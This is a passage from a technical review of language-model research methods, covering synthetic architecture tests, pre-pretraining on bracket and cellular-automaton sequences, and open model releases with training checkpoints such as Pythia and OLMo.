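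With no Wikipedia text, every model got at least 99% right. With 500 tokens of it, all the Transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the linear models ranged from 72% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, while both Transformers of that size scored above 97%. A popular test that hides an artificial "magic number" in a long text didn't reveal the problem at 500 tokens, because every model scored above 99%. Allen-Zhu suggests that a sentence this odd is easier to remember than an ordinary fact because it stands out.

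Allen-Zhu's two-step test gives three people's birth years, then states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33%. Even without added text, every model stayed within 5 points of that, except for the Transformers with 8 billion parameters, which scored about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of Wikipedia text removed most of their advantage. Allen-Zhu had expected models of this size to manage the task.

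### What the playground predicted

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the playground and checks each at two larger scales. The table gives them, with qualifications where the reported evidence does not support a simple yes.

| Finding in the playground | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon improves Transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
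| With Canon, reduced position encoding copes better with long texts | Yes | Yes, but not tested separately from Canon |
| Canon helps GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Yes for training loss, not for every benchmark |
| With Canon, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Differences within noise | Yes on the benchmark average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Yes, in unpublished runs |
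| Linear models are poor at retrieving information from a text | Yes, but less convincingly | Yes |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models fail | Nearly all models are close to guessing |

**Canon improves Transformers.** This is the playground's clearest success. Part 4.1 first appeared in May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the larger Transformers that July. The playground results correctly predicted the direction of the effect but were a poor guide to its size. Doubling the depth of reasoning on Depo corresponded to a gain of around 1 point on standard tests.

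**Position encoding.** With 5,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, longer than the texts they were trained on, plain Transformers almost never found the birth year. Transformers with Canon and reduced position encoding found it 27–70% of the time. The large runs did not include Canon with full position encoding, so we can't tell from them how much the reduction contributed.

Among the linear models, Canon lowered the training loss most for GLA5 and least for Mamba2 in every comparison. But on the benchmark average at 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points and GDN2 only 0.5. It is also unclear whether the playground predicted the order of these gains. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu calls the improvement for GDN "marginal" but describes notable gains for Mamba2 on Mano and Lano.

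The claim that GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 held on the benchmark average. We can't tell whether the part about GDN was a prediction, because Allen-Zhu added the GDN experiments after the first version of Part 4.1, and the current version already mentions the large runs. GLA also remained weaker than GDN on Mano in the playground.

Neither the playground runs nor the larger runs that compared the old output gate with the new, smaller one are public. Allen-Zhu lists the smaller gate among his predictions, but elsewhere describes it as new to the second study.

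The large runs confirmed the weakness in retrieval that had already appeared at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Other researchers had already found that models with a fixed-size memory are poor at copying text and looking up entries in a phone book.

**Multi-step retrieval.** The large runs neither support nor contradict this prediction, because the models that were supposed to differ nearly all failed.

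The size of the token saving and the failure of large models on two-step questions were new results. Part 4.1 also claimed that adding Canon "never hurts", which is missing from the list and turned out to be wrong. At 1.3 billion parameters, Mamba2 with Canon stayed 2–3 MMLU points below the version without it throughout the second half of training. Allen-Zhu calls this a genuine regression.

### Is the playground a better test than real pretraining?

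Allen-Zhu first judged the playground against real pretraining. He now argues that, for comparing architectures, the playground is closer to being the standard. His best example is Canon, whose benefit was indistinguishable from noise at 100 billion tokens but visible in every comparison of Transformers at 1 trillion. A team that trusted the smaller runs might have abandoned a useful design. But Allen-Zhu also used better data in the larger runs, so he can't say whether the data or the additional tokens made the difference.

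The playground separates architectures more widely, partly because he designed it to. For example, he repeats each Capo biography 100 times in training because the differences between architectures shrink at 1,000 repetitions. A large difference is useful only if it corresponds to a difference that matters in real training, and nobody knows whether it does for multi-step reasoning.

This reasoning could also become circular. If a large run that agrees with the playground confirms it, and a large run that finds no difference is treated as too insensitive to detect one, then only a clear reversal could count against the playground. Allen-Zhu warns that when two architectures have similar scores, the experiment often can't tell them apart. Yet he treats the similar scores of GLA5 and GDN2 as evidence that the delta rule adds little. The matching loss curves strengthen his case, but he argues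 elsewhere that loss reveals little about the skills a model uses to work with its prompt.

A fairer test would add two-step questions to large models' pretraining data so that the models could learn the missing skill. Researchers have already mixed synthetic arithmetic problems into real pretraining data. If Transformers learned to answer the two-step questions from fewer examples than linear models did, the playground's prediction would have held up in a test that could have refuted it. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining to improve models, but he doesn't report this comparison.

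The statistical evidence is also limited, because he used his budget to try several learning rates and kept the same fixed seed throughout. The Transformer runs formed eight matched pairs, and Canon had the higher benchmark average in all eight. Luck is unlikely to explain this, even though the pairs share a seed and so aren't fully independent. But the 0.2-point gap between GLA5 and GDN2 at 8 billion parameters could be noise, since no run was repeated with a different seed.

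The same person designed the playground, developed Canon in it and ran the large test. He scaled up designs that had done well in the playground, not a representative sample of the designs tested there, so the study can't show how often an architecture that would work at large scale does poorly in the playground.

Allen-Zhu estimates that one playground run takes 10 to 128 processor-hours, 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs. But testing one architecture on both versions of Depo and Brevo, and on Mano and Lano, at every size, difficulty and learning rate takes 336 runs. That adds up to 3,400 to 43,000 processor-hours, before counting Capo. By comparison, the large runs took about 7,000 hours at 1.3 billion parameters and 40,000 at 8 billion, on slightly faster processors. The playground saves the most compute when researchers want to test a single skill or many small changes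 to a design.

### Similar layers in other models

Much larger open models now use similar layers. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026, with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*). According to a guide from vLLM, a program for running language models, each Inkling layer has four short convolutions that span four tokens, the same width as Canon. They act on attention's keys, values and output, and on the output of the feed-forward part. The researcher Sebastian Raschka lists them among the details of Inkling that he has seen less often in other models. Allen-Zhu also points to Marin 535B-A23B, an open model with 535 billion parameters and short convolutions in similar positions.

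This shows that other developers consider such layers worth including in very large models. They may not have taken the idea from Canon, since short convolutions already had a long history. Measuring how much the layers help would still require a comparison with an otherwise identical model that lacks them.

A brief search found no independent replication of either study. The training recipes, code and results of all 64 runs are public, as are the weights of the 16 Transformers, so other researchers can easily retest those models. They would have to retrain the 48 linear models to check them.

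## Training on synthetic sequences before natural text

Allen-Zhu trained separate models on synthetic tasks and on web text. In pre-pretraining, researchers instead train one model on both, briefly on artificial sequences and then on natural text as in ordinary pretraining. If the model learns the text faster than an otherwise identical model that skipped the first stage, the two kinds of data may share something that a network can use. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what the data share, whereas they do when they fit a grammar to the statistics of text.

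### Brackets and automata

Most of the experiments use one of three kinds of sequence. In k-Dyck, brackets of k types are nested, as in ([{}]), so each closing bracket matches the most recent one still open. Phrases in a sentence nest in much the same way. In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Some languages, such as Swiss German, have similar crossing dependencies between words.

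The third kind comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once, each according to its neighbours. For example, in a ring of five cells, the rule might be that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from 00100, the next states are 01010 and 10001. A model that has learned the rule can predict that 11011 comes next.

In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network replaces the written rule. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) use a 12-by-12 grid whose cells have ten possible states. They draw the network's weights at random for each sequence and never train them, so every sequence follows its own rule. Each 2-by-2 block of cells becomes one token, which makes 10,000 possible tokens. They keep a sequence only if the compression program gzip can't shrink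 it to half its size, which removes the most predictable automata.

### Brackets in place of text

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained 160-million-parameter Pythia models on about 665 million tokens of C4, a collection of web text. They had first trained some of the models on brackets, some on a copying language with strings such as 123123, some on random strings, and some on other C4 text. One control had no first stage.

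Shuffled brackets gave the lowest final loss, after a first stage of only 500 steps (about 30 million tokens), and nested brackets came second. Both beat the extra web text. Copying didn't help, and random strings were worse than no first stage. The best amount of training was between 500 and 1,000 steps for both bracket languages, and too much did harm.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained first on shuffled brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss its control reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that the final losses differed by only around 0.6%. Loss falls so slowly late in training that a tiny improvement can take many tokens.

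Hu and colleagues propose that a useful artificial language must be hierarchical and also easy for a transformer to learn in a way that still works on longer strings. To check shuffled brackets, a network only needs to count the open brackets of each type. For nested brackets, it also has to identify which open bracket came last. This difference fits the order of the two results. The proposal fits less well with the finding that all four formal languages raised accuracy on the BLiMP grammar test, including copying, which has no hierarchy.

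### Larger gains from automata

Lee and colleagues report larger improvements. They measure perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It equals the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. The table shows results for 1.6-billion-parameter models that trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text after a short first stage.

| First stage | Final perplexity |
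|---|---|
| None | 14.66 |
| Automata | 13.82 |
| Brackets | 14.36 |
| Web text (C4) | 14.69 |
| Educational web text (FineWeb-Edu) | 14.66 |

Training first on 164 million tokens of automaton data lowered perplexity by 5.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text, the reduction was about 6%, and the model reached its control's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. Lee and colleagues gave one comparison model 1.6 billion tokens of extra natural text, ten times the amount of automaton data, but its final perplexity was still about 5% worse than that of the model trained on automata.

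The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a selection of BIG-bench tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%, but the single-attempt score was slightly lower than the control's.

Which automata worked best also depended on the text the model trained on next. For web text, the least compressible ones worked best, while for code the best ones compressed to 30–40% of their original size. Code compresses to about 32% and web text to 60–70%. This is some evidence that the benefit comes from a match between the synthetic sequences and the text, though Lee and colleagues tried only four bands of compressibility.

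### Seven billion parameters, and no clear gain in grammar

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Their synthetic data was mostly shuffled brackets. They used four data mixtures, three of which included code and mathematics. Each model trained on brackets for its first 500 steps, while a control trained on text from the same mixture for those steps.

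They judged the models by their average score on ten benchmarks instead of by loss. Bracket sequences raised this score by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, averaged over the mixtures. The extra text changed the score by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 points at the same sizes. At 7 billion parameters, where their budget allowed only one mixture, the gain from brackets averaged 0.6 points over the run and was 1.0 at the end.

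Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit to a grammatical prior, meaning a head start on the structure of sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for this prior in 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose in nine of them, but only one gain exceeded the fluctuation between checkpoints. Performance on repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved in all 12, and seven of those gains exceeded the fluctuation. They conclude that a model learns from brackets how to retrieve information from far back in the text.

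Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested other tasks as the first stage of training. Starting with automata, which have no nesting, helped about as much as starting with brackets, but starting with removing duplicates from a list cut the benchmark average by 7.2 points. They argue that brackets and automata require a model to find a particular earlier position, whereas a model can remove duplicates by keeping a record of what it has seen.

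The success of automata is good evidence that a first training stage can help without grammar-like structure. The BLiMP results are weaker evidence because the scores were very unstable. In the longer runs, the difference between the bracket model and its control ranged from +3.1 to −15.5 points. The retrieval account also has a problem, because if counting open brackets is enough for shuffled brackets, as in Hu and colleagues' analysis, a model can master them without finding any particular position.

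Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran most configurations only once, and fluctuation between checkpoints of one run doesn't show how much a new seed would change the result. Replications in other settings have been mixed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) lists results for models of 154 to 481 million parameters trained on brackets before text in several European languages. The Albanian results alone include changes from about −10% to +3%.

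### A better-tuned control

Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the initial standard deviation of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network, from 1 to 0.02. This improved the control's perplexity by 9.0%, and with this setting the automata no longer made a difference.

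Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation. They initialized a new network with random weights that had the same simple statistics as the automaton-trained ones. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for ordinary initialization and 16.32 for the automaton-trained weights. However, their method transfers all weights except those in the embeddings and the output layer, so this check probably left the embeddings at their original size.

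Stern and colleagues next tuned every method separately, including its starting weights, for a 336-million-parameter model. Training first on shuffled brackets or automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion tokens under the best starting weights. The gains with less text also took a lot of extra training. At 50 million tokens of text, the best automaton run trained on 500 million automaton tokens first, so the model processed 11 times as many tokens as its control.

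Stern and colleagues therefore also fixed the total compute, so any compute used on synthetic data left less for text. Training on synthetic data first never gave a significantly lower loss than training on text alone. In the largest test, which trained an 881-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, replacing 1% of the text with sequences of brackets or sequences generated by automata did not improve the loss or the average benchmark score.

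In the experiment with scarce text, the control could only reuse the same 100 million tokens, and it still beat every synthetic corpus on loss. But the compute budget of 10¹⁸ operations allowed the control, with its 561 million parameters, only about three passes through that text. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as new text. Their result doesn't show what would happen after 50 passes, when repetition has stopped helping and synthetic data might be more useful.

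### What the control does instead

Much of the disagreement comes from what the control model does while the other one trains on synthetic data.

| The control | What the comparison tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the first stage | Whether the synthetic data add anything | Gains in Hu, Lee and Yamaguchi; in Stern's best-tuned runs, only with 100 million tokens of text or fewer |
| Gets the same amount of extra natural text or compute | Whether synthetic data are better than more text | Synthetic data ahead in Hu and Lee, and in 10 of 12 comparisons in Yamaguchi; never significantly ahead on loss in Stern |
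| Repeats a limited text | How best to use compute when text is scarce | Repeated text ahead in Stern, at about three passes |

Two controls trained on the same amount of natural text can still differ in whether the optimiser is restarted between stages. Hu, Lee and Yamaguchi all restarted it, even when both stages were natural text. Stern and colleagues found that this restart raised the final loss, so they trained their natural-text control without one. The restart may therefore have put the text controls in the earlier studies at a disadvantage.

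The results from Yamaguchi and Stern are less contradictory than they look. Yamaguchi and colleagues report better benchmark scores but do not claim a lower loss. They also used a single weight initialization scheme throughout, so nobody knows how much of their gain would remain with a better one. Stern and colleagues trained no model above 1 billion parameters.

### Three explanations of a gain

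Training on synthetic sequences first can help if they share structure with text, so that the network can reuse a computation it learned on brackets or automata. It can also help by moving the weights to a better scale, which other training or a better random start might do equally well. The gain can also be an optimisation effect of the extra steps or of warming up the learning rate twice, unrelated to the data.

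A pure optimisation effect seems unlikely because the text controls had the same number of extra steps and gained little, and the random strings worsened performance.

Researchers have to vary the starting weights of both models to test whether better initial weights explain the gain. Only Stern and colleagues did this, and doing so removed the whole gain in their reproduction. The scale of the weights is the best available explanation for the gain in that experiment.

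Testing the effect of shared structure requires a different ablation, one that destroys the structure but keeps the surface statistics. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of shuffled brackets that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but did not follow the bracket rule. All of them helped less than the real brackets, though the imitation based on triples came closest. The rule therefore seems to matter, at least with the starting weights they used.

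Researchers have also looked for the reused computation inside the network. Attention is divided into units called heads, and Hu and colleagues kept the half that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, these heads alone predicted text better than random halves did. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention weights after the automaton stage lost more of the gain than resetting any other component. Their automaton-trained models also had 22 times as many heads that look up repeated tokens as untrained networks had. But models also develop such heads from text, so the comparison would be more informative after both models had trained on text.

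Stern and colleagues doubt that the learned computations survive, because their models quickly became worse at predicting brackets and automata once training on text began. When they spread the synthetic data through the whole run, the models kept the skill, but the loss on text did not improve significantly for every corpus. The forgetting alone doesn't show that the computations were lost, because a network could stop predicting brackets and still use the same attention heads for text.

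A stronger test would combine the two ablations by comparing real brackets with their imitations under several schemes for setting the starting weights, and tuning each combination separately. If the real brackets still gave better results under the best scheme, the case for shared structure would be much stronger.

### Transfer and resemblance

In Hu's and Lee's experiments, training first on brackets or automata worked better than training first on natural text, so a corpus's resemblance to language does not determine how well it transfers. A first stage seems to help when the model learns something useful from it that it would learn more slowly from text, and a corpus can provide this even if it is unlike text in almost every other way.

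The lack of a gain is just as hard to interpret, because an artificial corpus may share a lot with natural text and still add nothing if the model soon learns the same things from the text. This could be why the benefit in Stern's experiments disappeared between 100 million and 1 billion tokens.

For a more direct comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained models on either automaton sequences or text alone and measured the loss on the other kind of data. In both cases that loss fell at first, but later the losses on the two kinds of data diverged. They had replaced the words of each passage with automaton tokens, so the early improvement probably came from simple patterns such as repetition.

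A researcher who wants to study automata in place of text needs faithfulness under intervention, meaning that a change such as a new architecture affects how well a model learns both kinds of data in similar ways. None of these four studies tested this. Training on automata first can help a model learn text even if a new architecture would help it learn only one of the two.

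## Open model families with training checkpoints

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a realistic language model, but they can study one that its developer has released. With the final weights, they can test what the model does and examine its internals. To find out how training shaped the model, they also need a record of the training run.

### What a release should contain

With the training data, a researcher can count how often a model was trained on a particular fact. If she also has the data order, she can work out which documents the model had been trained on by a given step. The code and settings let her repeat the run. To continue training from a checkpoint, she also needs the optimiser's state, the running averages of past updates that help determine the next one. Without it, the new run diverges from the original even if she changes nothing else. Ideally, the release includes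 runs with several seeds.

A list of documents doesn't fully specify the data order. The Pythia training code shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated Pythia training runs with new seeds and published the shuffled text for each seed.

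In a talk on the Allen Institute's models, *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, Heineman (2026) defines a "fully open" model as one released with its weights, intermediate checkpoints, detailed recipes, data, code and documentation. His list does not include optimiser states or training runs repeated with different seeds.

| Release | Models | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints |
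|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, one seed each | 300 billion | 154 per run |
| PolyPythias | Five sizes from 14 to 410 million, ten seeds each | 300 billion | 154 per run |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | At least 1 trillion | Thousands in total |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 5.5 trillion for the larger model | Public |
| Amber | 7 billion | At least 1 trillion | Public |

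The ten seeds in PolyPythias include the original Pythia run. LLM360, a project to make language models fully transparent, released Amber and also Crystal, which is the same size as Amber but was trained on more code. Researchers also commonly use Hugging Face's SmolLM family for this kind of research. Its third version, SmolLM3, appeared in 2025.

### Which conclusions each kind of release supports

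In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out how much access different research questions require. They contrast closed models, which people can use only through a hosted interface, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

A closed model can change without notice. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% from March to June 2023. Nobody can repeat the comparison for GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has withdrawn its March and June versions. A closed product may also add hidden instructions, web search or filters to the language model, so researchers can't tell which part caused a behaviour.

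Closed models also return little besides text, and some tests need the probabilities a model assigns to particular words. Suppose that in a story, Marissa forgets to bring her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that understands the situation should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if some other word is more probable than both.

| Goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
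|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Measure what a model does | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, researchers can separate the model from the product around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the developer provides more than text | Enough |
| Explain internal mechanisms | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

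Open weights are often not enough to answer questions about training. To study how data shaped a behaviour, researchers may need the training data, checkpoints and gradients (the corrections computed at each training step). Training runs with several random seeds make the conclusions stronger. Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models available, but warn that openness does not make up for a badly chosen test.

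### Why the spacing of checkpoints matters

Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model: the untrained model, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a model reaches step 512 after 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of its training. The ten early checkpoints cover a period of rapid change that saving only every thousandth step would have missed.

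He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied one such change. To predict the next token, a language model compares its last hidden state, h, with another list of numbers, w, for each token in the vocabulary:

score of token v = h · w_v

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The lists w together form the readout, which the model learns during training, like its other weights. A score can therefore improve because the hidden state got better or because the readout did.

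At step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" became more probable. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was almost always right, while the model's own verb predictions were no better than chance. When this model appears to learn agreement therefore depends on how researchers measure it.

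Pythia's readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. In the 160-million-parameter model, the readout came to distinguish word categories such as animals, and for 33 of the 35 categories this ability improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. With checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, researchers would see the result of these changes without being able to follow them as they happened.

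Missing checkpoints can also distort the rest of the analysis. He et al. broke the readout of the 1-billion-parameter model into features, each a pattern shared by a group of tokens, and found that 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When they repeated the analysis without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did.

The evidence for this early reorganisation is weaker outside Pythia. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the readout changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1–3% of the way through pretraining, but this peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

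He and colleagues then trained four models with 31 million parameters each, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. At step 128, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the control's, but the final losses of all four models were within 0.06 of each other. A developer comparing the two recipes at step 128 would have expected a large advantage that later disappeared. The experiment used one run per setting and stopped after 10 billion tokens. The readout also made up about 42% of these models' parameters, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

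### Fifty runs and two outliers

When a model family has only one training run per size, researchers can't separate the effect of size from random variation between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore trained each of the five smallest Pythia models nine more times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time, bringing the total to fifty runs including the original five.

They compared final accuracy on four tests where every model beat guessing. Only two of the fifty runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of these tests. Those two were also the only runs whose loss had spiked during training.

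Two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both were among the ten with 410 million parameters, the largest size. A researcher who chose two of those ten at random, one as the experiment and one as the control, would have a 38% chance of getting at least one outlier. She could easily mistake a failed run for the effect of an intervention.

Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement reached about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because the models all defaulted to the same wrong choice, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. A benchmark average from one run is therefore fairly informative, but a claim about how models answer a particular question requires several seeds.

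To look for warning signs in the weights, they computed statistics such as the weights' size and spread at every checkpoint, then used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back to earlier ones. Both outliers began to leave the usual path long before their test scores dropped.

The states also carried over from most of the smaller models to the 410-million-parameter models. When van der Wal and colleagues defined the states using the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter models, the time each 410-million-parameter run spent in each state accounted for 96–97% of the variation in final scores. When they used the 14-million-parameter models, it accounted for only 18%.

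The high figures are less impressive than they look. With only ten runs, a regression on the time spent in five states would explain about 44% of the variation on average even if the scores were random. Much of the variation also came from the two outliers, so the result mostly shows that the method can recognise a failed run. The method can't yet save much compute by stopping such runs early, because reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

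Van der Wal and colleagues also tracked how well probes could extract seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models. The curves for models of different sizes correlated at 0.94 or more, and the researchers conclude that small models are a good guide to larger ones. The correlations only modestly support faithfulness in behaviour, because any two curves that rise steeply and then level off will correlate strongly.

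### The same phases in different architectures

PolyPythias varies the seed and size but keeps the architecture and data source fixed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) varies those too. It analyses 1,418 model checkpoints, some from Pythia and PolyPythias and others from GPT-2 models trained on a different collection of web text.

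They also trained 18 small models, six each with the Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network) architectures. For each seed, they used the same text in the same order for all three architectures, so differences between the architectures could not come from the data.

The researchers recorded the probabilities that each instance gave to words in tens of thousands of natural sentences absent from the training data. They then tried to predict the logarithms of these probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability (how often it follows the four words before it, as "tea" follows "a cup of hot"), and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

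All the models went through the same three phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed word frequency, and similarity of meaning began to matter too. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of the 5-gram probability rose. Finally, the influences levelled off. The three quantities explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions when frequency mattered most. This share later fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models.

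The phases occurred in the same order in every model, but at different points in training. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one. A small model can therefore be used to predict the order of the phases in a larger one, but not to reliably predict their timing.

This order fits Cagnetta and colleagues' theory that a model needs more data to use longer contexts. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token may itself force models through these phases, whatever their architecture. Their evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from models with 130 to 169 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens. Pythia processes that much text in its first 1,000 steps, so these runs cover only the beginning of training.

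The phases also describe the simplest part of what models learn. The three quantities explained the least about the largest Pythia models late in training, when those models had begun to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so the abilities people most want to explain may depend on factors these quantities leave out.

### The order in which skills appear

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which models learn skills in a similar order and learn simple skills before the combinations built from them. This goes further than the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a model learns skills one after another but no skill depends on another.

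One study introduced 91 short tasks, 53 simple and 38 composite. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and a composite version is to turn it into "RUNNING". The study tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360. It used about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of each training run, and counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

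To compare two models, they used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both learned the skills in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early, then changes of letter case, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally harder tasks and most of the combinations.

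The evidence that models learn component skills before composite ones is weaker, and suggests a tendency rather than a rule. In 54 of the 76 cases Liu and colleagues checked, the composite skill appeared no earlier than its components. In the other 22 cases (29%), it appeared earlier than one component (19 cases) or both (three cases).

The agreement between models also depends on what counts as learning. When the threshold was half of each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation dropped to 0.53. Liu and colleagues argue that the fixed threshold is more meaningful. A model whose best score on a task is 10% passes the relative threshold at 5%, when it can hardly do the task.

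But a fixed threshold can exaggerate agreement. Skills that a model never learned tied for last in its order, so two models' orders could match on a skill that neither had learned. Part of the 0.81 may therefore come from the same tasks being hard for all the models, which is less surprising than a shared order of learning.

The checkpoints were also far apart. Liu and colleagues give the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Even at 20 billion, all of Pythia's early checkpoints would fall within the first gap. The study can show that copying comes before translation, but not the order in which the very first skills appear.

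Finally, they tested whether a model's internal activations can be used to predict when it will learn a skill. For each task, they averaged these activations over prompts the model had answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves. By comparing a composite task's average with those of the other tasks, they could predict its learning curve without using any of the composite task's scores from training. The predictions explained 68–84% of the variation, depending on the model.

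Using only simple tasks for the comparison raised the average error by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy, so knowing when a model learned the parts was a much poorer guide to when it would combine them. The good predictions may therefore rely on similar composite tasks in the comparison. For instance, translating into French and capitalising the result is very similar to doing the same in Spanish.

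### What checkpoints can't settle

Checkpoints show when something appears but not why. Models may learn to copy before they translate because translation builds on copying, or because ordinary text gives them more practice at copying. Both explanations predict the same order, so researchers have to change the training and run it again to tell them apart. He and colleagues retrained with a different learning rate for the readout, and other researchers have retrained OLMo models with changed data.

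Comparing sizes within a family doesn't solve this problem. All ten Pythia models were trained on the same data with largely the same recipe, so a pattern they share might come from the recipe. Comparing families doesn't isolate the cause either, because Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in architecture, tokenizer, data and training settings, and any of these could explain a difference in results. With the 18 models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on matched data, researchers can test whether a pattern depends on architecture, but only at a small scale.

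The best-documented runs are the least like current models. Pythia has many checkpoints from early in training and, for its smaller sizes, ten seeds. But it was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the number used for the larger Olmo 3 model, and its small models do no better than chance on several of the harder tests. Many seeds are available only for models of at most 410 million parameters, so a researcher who needs a modern model may have to rely on a single run.

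None of the four studies of training dynamics covers reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers document that stage, but researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints and repeated seeds for it too in order to look for phases or a shared order of skills. Pythia has no reinforcement learning checkpoints because its developers trained only base models.

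## Pretraining runs with documents added or removed

To find out what a model learns from particular documents, researchers add or remove them, train again and compare the new model with a control run on the original text:

effect of the documents = result after the change − result of the control run

Ideally, both runs also start from the same initial weights and use the same order for the text they share. Their scores can still differ by chance. Suppose a test score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two runs that differ only in their seeds will differ by more than 2.8 points about one time in twenty, so a 2-point gap between one changed run and one control would be weak evidence of an effect. Using the same seed for both should reduce chance differences, but researchers can't tell by how much unless they repeat the pair.

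### Continuing from a checkpoint

The most direct design is to train two models from scratch, one with the documents and one without. Researchers can use less compute by starting from an open model's checkpoint, restoring the optimiser's state and continuing training on changed data. This works well for adding documents but badly for removing them, because the model has already trained on the text researchers want to remove.

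Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used this method to track individual facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* GPT-4 wrote passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the models could not already know the answers. Each passage came with 15 test sentences in which the model had to supply a phrase. Five repeated sentences from the passage, five reworded them, and five required the model to combine information from several of them.

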